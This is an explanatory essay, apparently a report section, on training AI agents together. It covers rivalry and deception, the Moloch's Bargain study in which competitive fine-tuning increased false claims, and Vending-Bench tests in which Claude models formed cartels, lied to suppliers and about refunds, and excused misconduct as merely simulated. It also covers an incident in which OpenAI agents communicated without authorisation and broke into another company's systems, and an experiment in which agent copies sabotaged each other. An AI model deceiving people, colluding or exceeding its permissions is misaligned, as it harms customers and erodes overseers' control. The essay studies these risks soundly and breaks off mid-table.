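Splitting information among agents can even make a team do worse than a single agent. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers on when to use fewer subagents and move their work into the main agent.

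### Where the capability comes from

None of these systems is a clear example of co-evolution. Kimi's coordinator learned to work with fixed subagents. The other teams ran many copies of a model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said it trained those copies together.

Kimi K2.5 gives some idea of what a model can do without a team of agents. *Kimi K2.5* describes a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and then about 15 trillion more of text and images. Moonshot then trained it on example answers and used reinforcement learning on tasks such as reasoning and coding. Without a team, the finished model scored 96.1% on the 2025 AIME maths competition and 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Moonshot tested the team on research and other large jobs that agents can easily divide, so we can learn little from those results about whether training a coordinator improves reasoning in general.

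Better models have also raised BrowseComp scores more than teams have. In Moonshot's tests, a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent scored 57.8 when it could manage its history. The later Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 alone, 26.5 points higher, and using a team added 4.2. The test conditions may have differed, and points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. For Mythos 5, using a team substantially reduced the share of wrong answers, from 12.0% to 6.7%.

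It is hard to say exactly what made the individual models better. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Scaling Science* describes a team that studies how reinforcement learning behaves with larger models, more computation and longer tasks, and uses the findings to train the company's frontier models. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* identified no clear breakthrough behind its improvement.

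The public evidence suggests that today's strongest models owe most of their ability to pretraining and to reinforcement learning on single agents. Running many copies of a model lets them attempt problems that would take one agent years. No comparable evidence shows that co-evolution has contributed much to these models, but the companies keep most details of their training secret. If a company had used a proposer and a solver to generate part of a model's training data, outsiders could not tell from the model's benchmark scores or from what teams of its copies achieved.

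## Why might this be a dangerous way to build capable AI?

AlphaZero is superhuman at chess, but it can only play board games. Similar training would be more worrying if developers used it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has listed eight claims about how interactions between AI systems could affect the risks. The first three are that training agents together is one of the most likely ways to build AGI, that it is one of the most dangerous, and that standard safety techniques won't work on it. The fourth is that such training could also make new safety techniques possible. Ngo thought all eight claims deserved investigation but did not believe that all of them were true as stated.

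The case for danger has five steps:

1. Living among other people made humans intelligent, so learning among other agents could do the same for AI.
2. Rivalry rewards agents for predicting, deceiving and overpowering each other.
3. These skills are useful outside the training game too, so agents will go on using them.
4. Designers cannot prevent this by choosing the right reward, because the reward doesn't determine what agents learn from each other.
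5. Later training on the tasks people want done may not remove the motives that agents acquired along with the skills.

### Did rivalry make humans intelligent?

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes do well on laboratory tests of reasoning when life in the wild seems to demand little of it. He spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and found that they had plenty of food, few predators and little to do "but eat, sleep and play". Even chimpanzees, which use sticks to fish for termites, learn how through imitation or trial and error.

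Humphrey argued that the hard problems came from other apes. He compared this to Robinson Crusoe, whose life on the island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. An animal that wants to change another's behavior has to consider several possible responses and plan a reply to each, like a chess player. If the animals that outwit their neighbors have more offspring, the next generation will be cleverer on average, and its members will need more intelligence to outwit each other. Humphrey called this a "ratchet". He expected it to stop only when intelligence became a burden, for instance because animals spent so long on social disputes that they had too little time to find food.

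Biologists still disagree about how much of this is right. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, compared 128 primate species. Species with more complex social lives tended to have larger brains for their body size, and leaf-eaters tended to have smaller ones. Their best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, the distance a species travels each day, a proxy for how hard it is to find food, generally predicted brain size better than population density, a proxy for social complexity.

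*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) challenges the rivalry theory more directly. Its mathematical model calculates the brain size that evolves when individuals get energy by foraging alone, cooperating, outsmarting a peer or competing in pairs. Human-sized brains evolved when a large share of the challenges came from the environment and individuals could keep learning throughout life, perhaps from others' accumulated knowledge. Rivalry started arms races, but these didn't produce stable, human-sized brains because brain tissue needs so much energy. Cooperation favored smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

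The model leaves out some of what Humphrey cared about, such as the manipulation of information, and brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence. The model also may not apply to AI. A developer can buy more computing power, so the constraint that ended the arms races in the model might not end one between programs.

Researchers could test the claim about AI without settling the history of apes. They could train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some alone and some among rivals, and compare them on unrelated tasks. If the copies trained among rivals did clearly better, that would support Ngo's first claim. The evidence so far counts against it, since there is little sign that co-evolution has contributed much to today's strongest models.

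### When deception pays

A simplified poker game shows why an agent might learn to deceive without any reward for deception itself. There is $1 in the pot. Ann knows whether her hand will win, and the chances are even. She can bet $1, and Bob must then either fold or pay $1 to see her cards. If she is bluffing, Bob gains $2 by calling: the pot and her bet. If she isn't, he loses $1. When a share q of her bets are bluffs, calling earns Bob on average

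2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

and folding earns him nothing. If Ann never bluffs, Bob does best to fold every time, and then she could win the pot with any hand by betting. If more than a third of her bets are bluffs, Bob should always call. In equilibrium, exactly a third of them are bluffs. An algorithm that learns only from its winnings will therefore tend to discover bluffing.

How much competition rewards deception depends on the game. In chess, both players can see the whole board, so there is much less to lie about. But agents in more realistic settings usually have private information. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which agents with partly conflicting interests shared a communication channel, and one of them learned to use it to manipulate the others.

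They also suspect that it matters whether an agent's reward depends on its own score or on how far it is ahead. Suppose a hostile move takes 1 point from an agent and 3 from its rival. The move lowers the agent's reward by 1 if that reward is its own score, but raises it by 2 if the reward is its own score minus its rival's. OpenAI Five's training used the second kind of reward so that the two teams wouldn't leave each other alone. Nobody yet knows whether this kind of reward makes language models more prone to conflict in general. A good test would be to train copies of a model on the same game with each type of reward, then give them new partners.

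One objection is that honesty and cooperation also evolved among rivals. Humphrey himself thought the comparison with chess left out the crucial fact that social animals feel sympathy and to some extent adopt each other's goals, whereas a good chess player plays only to win. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a plan to imitate the evolutionary forces that made humans cooperative, by training agents in a world that rewards honesty, teamwork and corrigibility (accepting correction from people).

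The objection shows that competition doesn't always favor deceit. Agents have less reason to lie when they meet repeatedly, remember who lied and can refuse to deal with liars. Ann and Bob play only one hand, so a reputation for honesty wouldn't help her. If agents still became more deceptive in games where lying reliably lost them future partners, that would be much better evidence for Ngo's concern than a poker program that bluffs.

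A second objection is that an agent can learn to deceive without any rivals. Ngo suggested that an AI trained only to answer questions might be safer, but someone has to judge its answers. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that human judges reward AI for saying what the judges believe is true. If a judge is wrong about one question in ten, an AI that always tells the truth earns a reward 90% of the time, while one that always agrees with the judge earns it every time. This weakens the claim that the alternatives are better, though it doesn't make training against rivals any safer. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that agents trained with rivals deceive people more often than equally capable agents trained with human judges.

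Language models also start such training having already learned a great deal about human strategy, from text about con artists and tyrants as well as fair dealing and forgiveness. Hammond and colleagues note that human-written text can pass on habits that make conflict worse, such as vengefulness or the mistaken belief that one side can gain only if the other loses. Competition may therefore lead a model to use deceptive skills it already has more than it creates new ones. That could happen quickly, because the model wouldn't have to discover those skills by trial and error. So deceptive messages from a trained model need to be compared with the original model's output, as Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment" did.

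### Do the skills and motives carry over?

Predicting what someone else knows and wants is useful in almost any job that involves people. A negotiator can use this skill to mislead a buyer, and a tutor can use it to work out why a pupil is confused. Humphrey thought people had also come to apply social thinking to things that aren't social. He thought gamblers who keep betting on red after a run of losses are treating the roulette wheel as if it will eventually respond to them. He also speculated that farming began when people treated plants a little like social partners, caring for them and adjusting to how they responded.

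Evidence from lemurs suggests that the effect of social life may be narrower. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 animals from six primate species. Species that usually live in larger groups did better on a test of social cognition, but group size did not predict performance on a nonsocial test.

If AI works the same way, competition may be a poor route to general intelligence, because skill at handling rivals won't make an agent much better at physics. But the agent could still be dangerous if it used its skill at deceiving rivals on customers or supervisors, since dealing with them is also a social task. The hide-and-seek agents' mixed results on new tasks are weak evidence about this risk, because those tasks involved counting and moving objects.

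An agent can also have a skill without being inclined to use it everywhere, just as a person can bluff at poker and still be honest with friends. Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction between an agent's capabilities and its dispositions, which are tendencies that affect how it pursues whatever goal it has. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with successful strategies passing to later agents. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often stayed below 60%. Hammond and colleagues say that the models had similar capabilities, so the differences probably came from their dispositions. These models are now old, and the experiment did not train them against each other, so it doesn't show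 where their dispositions came from.

Researchers would need to test a model outside the game to find out whether competition had given it a motive to deceive. Lying to a user who had asked for honesty would be worrying, especially if the lie didn't help with the task. If the model bluffed only in games whose rules allow bluffing, it may have learned how to deceive without gaining a motive to do so.

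### When the reward no longer predicts the result

Developers usually try to make AI safe by rewarding the behavior they want. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why this is harder in open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new kinds of behavior, as evolution does. They distinguish three things that people often confuse. Their case study is human evolution, for which they imagine a designer who wanted to produce beneficial intelligence.

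| | Meaning | In human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer really wants | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the process actually rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents want | Food, sex, company and so on |

In ordinary training, designers usually reward a program fairly directly for what they want, such as sorting photographs correctly. In open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something useful. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction without directly rewarding intelligence, and someone who knew only those two incentives could hardly have predicted mathematics.

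Agents can develop desires that differ from the incentives that shaped them. Hunger helped people's ancestors survive, but it can lead to obesity where food is plentiful. Sexual desire encouraged reproduction, but contraception lets people satisfy it without having children.

Ngo applied this to agents that learn from each other. Developers trained the language model GPT-3 directly to produce text, whereas humans developed language only because it indirectly helped them survive and reproduce. He added that it may be unclear what good behavior would look like in a simulated world whose tasks don't correspond to anything people want done. A designer can reward an agent for helping a person write a report, but the equivalent in a game of hide-and-seek is harder to identify.

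*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes open-ended systems as having no fixed, explicit objective, so guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system changes. Most self-play systems built so far, however, have had a fixed objective. AlphaZero's objective throughout training was to win, and the hide-and-seek reward stayed the same while the agents' behavior kept changing. The designers of these systems knew what they were rewarding but could not tell from the reward what the agents would learn.

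Unexpected motives can be good. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, depends on humans not devoting themselves entirely to reproduction. They also leave open whether designers could learn to steer an open-ended process. They propose running such a system for a while, copying it, and continuing each copy with different random choices. If the copies ended up behaving similarly, designers could predict the result from earlier runs even when the reward didn't reveal it, but if they diverged widely, testing one run would be little help in predicting the next. The early stages of hide-and-seek were repeatable, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody has shown the same for motives in a more capable system.

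### Can later training remove the motives?

Before releasing an agent trained in a competitive simulation, developers would normally fine-tune it, which means training it further on the tasks they want it to do. Ngo worries that fine-tuning might not override dangerous motives that the agent acquired during a much longer period of competition. People's appetite for sugar and fat, for example, is a motive that has outlasted the conditions that made it useful.

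But animal breeding is good evidence that later shaping can substantially change an agent's character, even after a competitive past. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people bred friendly dogs from wolves, and that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations.

The comparison is imperfect because breeders could see which foxes were tame, and a fox is unlikely to pretend. An agent that has become good at predicting others might work out what its trainers want to see, and behave well during fine-tuning while keeping its earlier motives. Hammond and colleagues suggest testing for this kind of problem by giving an agent a chance to betray others in a situation that implies nobody is watching.

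They also list the effect of fine-tuning among the questions that remain largely unanswered. A fair experiment would take two copies of a model, train one among rivals, and then give both the same fine-tuning. The results would support Ngo's concern if the copy trained among rivals remained more deceptive in unfamiliar situations, and would weaken it if the difference disappeared and did not return. But if a few more competitive games quickly brought the deception back, that might show only that the model still had the skill, as one would expect of a model that had once learned to play well.

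### Selection among finished products

Hendrycks argues that AI could become selfish even if nobody trained agents against each other, simply because companies copy the systems that do well. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. AI agents can have different goals, abilities and limits on what they may do.
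- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy an agent, modify it, or reuse its data and design.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. Users may prefer an agent that is cheaper or more effective.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. In his example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better. An agent that a business has come to depend on is hard to switch off, so it will also tend to outlast one that is easy to remove.

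Even a small advantage can matter if it lasts. Suppose 1% of agents have the weaker rule and spread 10% faster than the others in each round of copying. The ratio of these agents to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 50 rounds they make up about 54% of the population, and after 100 rounds over 99%. But if people find and remove more than about 9% of these agents each round, the factor falls below 1 and they slowly die out.

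The example shows why Hendrycks must also assume that competition will be strong enough to overwhelm human control. He accepts that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could prevent this, but he expects competition to prevail, partly because it has already led developers to adopt systems they understand less well than the programs of the 1990s.

He also argues that the usual sources of cooperation in nature won't protect people. Animals return favors when they can expect something back, but a far more capable AI might have little to gain from humans. Animals also help their relatives, and AI agents are more closely related to each other than to humans. Cooperative groups can beat less cooperative ones, but a group made up only of AI agents might beat one that includes people. He concludes that even if AI agents evolve to be honest and cooperative with each other, as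 some people hope, they might not treat humans the same way.

The three conditions guarantee that a population will change, but they don't determine the direction. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is the web browser, and Chrome spread largely because it did more of what users wanted. Buyers may likewise prefer an AI that doesn't lie to them. But an AI can also spread by only seeming useful, so this pressure works best where users can check what they are getting.

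His argument would look stronger if, among equally capable systems, those with weaker limits on their behavior consistently gained users, or if successive versions became more deceptive as competition increased. It would look weaker if users and regulators reliably drove such systems out of the market. Either result would be evidence about competition between products, but we would learn little from it about the effects of training agents together.

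### Instability and group behavior

Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can make groups of AI agents dangerous. One is selection pressures, including those that Hendrycks describes. Two others, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, can arise even if no single agent has a bad motive.

Learning can become unstable when agents keep reacting to each other's changes. A single agent using Q-learning, the method behind the pricing experiments, will find the best policy under fairly mild conditions, but several agents using it at once may cycle between policies instead. In some simple games, learning becomes chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different result, and this chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows. A small change in a setting, such as how often agents experiment, can also make the system switch abruptly to a different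 pattern of behaviour.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no cases of chaotic learning among the most advanced AI systems. Their main real-world example of instability is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market faster than people could react. The crash doesn't show what happens when agents learn from each other, since programs with fixed rules can also set off a chain reaction. Researchers could isolate the effect of learning by running the same group of agents twice, once with agents that keep learning and once with frozen copies.

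Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, and it makes sense to describe the colony as trying to build it. Similarly, a program that plans research, another that predicts how molecules behave and a third that makes chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. Fixed programs can combine in this way, but agents that learn from each other could divide up the work and share information more effectively.

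In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called this discussion speculative and said they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that some of the threats they warned about have since become real. It also explains why testing agents one at a time may not be enough. For example, each agent in a team might stop when a person tells it to, but the team might carry on because other agents take over its work. If teams were always as safe as their members, this concern would be much weaker. To connect it with co-evolution, researchers would also have to show that teams of agents trained together are harder to stop than teams of equally capable agents trained separately.

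## Has training for competition made language models less honest?

If competition rewards deception, training a language model to beat competitors should make it less honest. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by training two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. The trained models won more often, and in most cases they also made more false claims. In 2026, Anthropic removed some business training from one of its Claude models after linking that training to dishonesty in the previous version.

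### Winning over an audience

El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. They gave each model real documents and told it to stay truthful while turning Amazon descriptions of electronics products into sales pitches, political candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social-media posts.

For every document, the model wrote two competing versions. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 audience members with different biographies. Each commented on both versions and picked one.

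The simpler of the two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. If a is the document and m* is the winning version with its reasoning, training reduces the average of

−log π(m* | a)

which makes the model π more likely to write messages like m*. Suppose one pitch for a watch case mentions soft silicone, the other doesn't name the material, and 13 of the 20 customers prefer the first. Training reinforces the first pitch whether or not the case is made of silicone. The customers can't check, because they see only the pitches and not the product description. One trained model did make this claim about a case for a Garmin watch, although the description never mentioned silicone.

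The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments t₁ to t₂₀ on the two versions m₁ and m₂. It adds this term to the loss:

−Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂), summed from i = 1 to 20

A comment can show which part of a message appealed to the reader, while a vote shows only which message won. Text feedback produced somewhat larger gains on average.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new documents for each contest. The audience chose between the trained model's messages and the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. A stronger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source document and flagged false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

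| Contest | Model | Win rate against the original | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

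The most striking change was in Qwen's social-media posts, where El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation. That percentage is correct but makes the change sound larger than it was, since the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one post, the model gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80, when the article said at least 78.

The changes in sales were much smaller. Flagged pitches rose from about 23 to 27 for Llama and from 9 to 13 for Qwen. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, but repeating the check doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. They also had people check 20 examples of each kind of flagged behavior. The people mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but 20 examples are too few to tell whether an increase of a third of a percentage point is real.

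Some of the paper's headline comparisons also combine results from different models. The paper sets a 4.9% gain in vote share beside a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the gain came from Llama with text feedback and the rise came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The general pattern holds when results are matched by model and training method, as in the table, but the trade-off is less neat than the summary suggests.

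Llama's social-media posts are the exception, since they won more often after training and contained fewer false claims. With text feedback, the two models started far apart and both ended at around 5%, so training may have moved them towards a style that this audience liked. Two models are not enough to confirm that, but Llama's result shows that a model can become more competitive without becoming less truthful.

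El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric as misalignment, because it can oversimplify issues and set groups against each other. Such rhetoric increased in every case. For example, one trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" where the original had only praised the candidate as a defender of the Constitution. But a candidate may sincerely hold such views, so this is weaker evidence of dishonesty than an invented product feature.

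### What the simulated audience leaves out

The sales results also held with real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated win rate.

But the participants were no more able than the simulated customers to check whether a description was true. In a real market, a buyer can return a case made of the wrong material, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims, which might reduce the effect.

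The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. They repeated the experiment after replacing each audience member's biography with their age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. The table shows the average relative change in each kind of flagged behavior across both models and both training methods.

| Behavior | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
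|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

With the second audience, the models improved their average win rates by at least as much as before, but election disinformation did not increase on average. The pressure to win was the same in both experiments, but changing the audience changed the kind of message that won.

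This makes it hard to say how much of the harm came from competition. In training, each message competed only with another message from the same model, and the audience never learned to be more suspicious. Training a model alone to get high ratings from these customers would have encouraged it to invent selling points in much the same way. The experiment therefore supports Hendrycks's warning about judges who reward what they believe is true at least as strongly as his warning about rivals. To separate the two effects, El and Zou could train another copy of each model on ratings of single messages. They could also train a copy on messages picked at random, since fine-tuning may affect accuracy whatever the audience prefers.

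Companies have obvious reasons to train models this way, and few technical barriers stop them. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task. They report no comparable restrictions on training a model for sales or social-media engagement.

### The training Anthropic removed

The evidence about commercial models comes mainly from simulated vending-machine businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by the company Andon Labs, in which a model runs one of these businesses for a simulated year. The model starts with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, keeps the machine stocked and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

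Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in the same market, each with its own vending machine. They can email each other, trade with each other, and report a competitor for unfair behavior. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) had formed price cartels in these tests, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

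Claude Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which are agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that "this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and that Anthropic therefore removed the training for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found no cases in Opus 4.8 of the lying or power-seeking it had seen in the earlier models. The new model still fixed prices, though less often, so the Cooperative AI Foundation goes too far when it describes the bad behaviors as having disappeared. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether an agreement with its competitors amounted to collusion, went ahead anyway and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that broke such agreements.

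When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, its reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment. It rejected one invitation to collude as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons, such as that integrity matters more than short-term gains. A model that behaves well mainly to avoid punishment may behave worse when it expects none, so the improvement could be less reliable than the lower rate of misconduct suggests.

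### What Opus 4.8 lost

Opus 4.8 also made much less money. The table shows the final balances Anthropic reports for the single-player test at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, according to Andon Labs. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 also negotiated prices about half those Opus 4.8 accepted. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

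These losses seem to result from removing the training, which had covered both business skills and resistance to cheats. Anthropic gives the same explanation. But some of the model's mistakes had little to do with bargaining or fraud. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It also charged more for a Coke than its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped.

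The effort setting also accounts for part of the gap. Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7 at maximum effort but only 27% less at high effort. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made the model lose track of useful details. The 27% gap is therefore a better rough guide to how much the change in training reduced earnings, although other differences between the models could have contributed to it.

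These results don't show that a model must be dishonest to resist being cheated. An agent can refuse to pay a suspicious fee without lying. The removed training may have taught useful caution and dishonest bargaining together because both made money in its tasks. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve the model's business ability while keeping its behavior ethical.

### The return of misconduct in Fable 5

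Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days after the company's report on Opus 4.8, calls the next model, Claude Fable 5, a partial step back. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices.

Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in its Arena matches against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

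Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may explain part of the difference. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate with competitors was also more than twice as high.

The model's reasoning was often contradictory. In one run, it described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs cautiously suggests that the model may decide which offences it is willing to commit by how easily they could be detected rather than by how much harm they would do.

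It is unclear whether Fable 5 received training similar to what Anthropic removed from Opus 4.8. If it did, the return of misconduct would strengthen Anthropic's explanation. Otherwise, some other part of the training must be able to produce similar behavior, and removing the business component would only partly fix the problem.

### Other explanations for the Claude results

The strongest reason to take Anthropic's explanation seriously is that the company knows how it trained its models and had a commercial reason to keep a component that made them better at business. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 across a range of tasks and much less likely to leave flaws in computer code unreported. A general improvement in honesty could have reduced lying in Vending-Bench even without the change to business training. Comparing two models trained identically except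 for the business training component would show how much it mattered.

Vending-Bench itself encourages ruthless behavior, because the only goal is to finish with as much money as possible. A model can raise its score by refusing to pay a refund, and no real customer loses anything. This could explain why models misbehave in the test at all. Models can also fix prices without special training for competition. But the test's goal is a poorer explanation for the differences between models, since they all had the same one.

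Models may also behave differently because they recognise the simulation. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both often recognised it. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons like this might treat real customers better. However, when Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Opus 4.8 that reflected awareness of being tested, the model's behavior changed only modestly. This is mildly reassuring about tests in general, but it doesn't rule out the effect in Vending-Bench, where models openly used the simulation as an excuse.

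The number of runs is also small. The Arena results for Fable 5 come from only five runs. Even the difference between 9 cartels in 12 runs and 4 in 12 is not conclusive, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

GPT-5.5's results show that a model can succeed in the Arena without behaving like Opus 4.7. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited Andon Labs' results to claim that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 had lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs later found that GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Fable 5 while refusing every invitation to collude.

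The Arena's rules may help to explain this. If two sellers agree to raise their prices and a third stays out, customers looking for the cheapest drink will go to the third, so a cartel that doesn't include every seller can lose its members money. In the single-player test, where no rival machines can undercut a model, Opus 4.7 still held the record when Fable 5 came out. Its skill at bargaining and avoiding fraud helped it there, and dishonesty may have helped too, but the scores don't separate the two effects.

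### Learning to trust other agents too much

Training agents to cooperate carries an opposite risk, since they may follow each other when they shouldn't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated during internal security tests and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the problem to training.

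In some of its training tasks, OpenAI lets a model delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. OpenAI found rare cases where agents without these tools still found ways to communicate during training. It believes this began when agents carried over a habit from multi-agent training, where communication was allowed, to tasks where it was not. The behavior became more common during one training run.

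OpenAI also found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, though some refused to join in with what the others were doing.

Will Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, writes that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making the agents defer to each other. In its own account, OpenAI links multi-agent training to the unauthorised communication and discusses deference as a separate finding. The link Anderson describes is still plausible, because a subagent normally succeeds by doing what its coordinator asks and may rarely need to check whether the request is legitimate. If it learns to treat messages from other agents as instructions, it could do the same with messages from an agent that has no authority over it.

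Agents might also have learned to communicate simply because it helped them finish difficult tasks. Anderson considers this possibility more worrying than a side effect of subagent training, because developers can change how they train subagents but can't avoid giving capable models difficult tasks. He suggests finding out whether Anthropic uses similar subagent training, since comparing companies could help show which kind of training produces the behavior.

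Other ways of rewarding teams could cause different problems. If each agent is rewarded for how much it seems to have contributed, an agent can gain by claiming credit for others' work or by hiding its own so that others can't use it. If a team can write only a limited amount of text, its agents may develop compressed messages that people find hard to read. Anderson presents these as risks to watch for, without experiments showing how common they would be.

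OpenAI has responded by building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. These resemble some of the training Anthropic removed, which was also meant to stop other agents from manipulating a model. The important difference may be that lying to a supplier can increase profits in a business simulation, but lying brings no obvious benefit in a task that rewards the model for refusing an instruction and reporting it. But Anderson warns that pressure to resist other agents could also make a model hold more firmly to its current goal, making it harder for people to correct.

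## What do finished models do when their goals collide?

After a company releases a model, copies of it meet agents that work for other people and have other goals. In 2026 Anthropic and the company Emergence AI staged such encounters. The models' neural networks stayed the same throughout these studies, so the agents adapted only by reading messages, logs and their own notes, and new copies started each run without that information. The studies show how trained models adjust to each other within one run, but they can't show what models would learn from training on many such runs, as they would in co-evolution.

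### Three copies, three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to move a piece of software from Python, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. All three had administrator rights, and each episode lasted four hours. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They cut off each other's access, shut down each other's programs and disguised hostile code as something harmless. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

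| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
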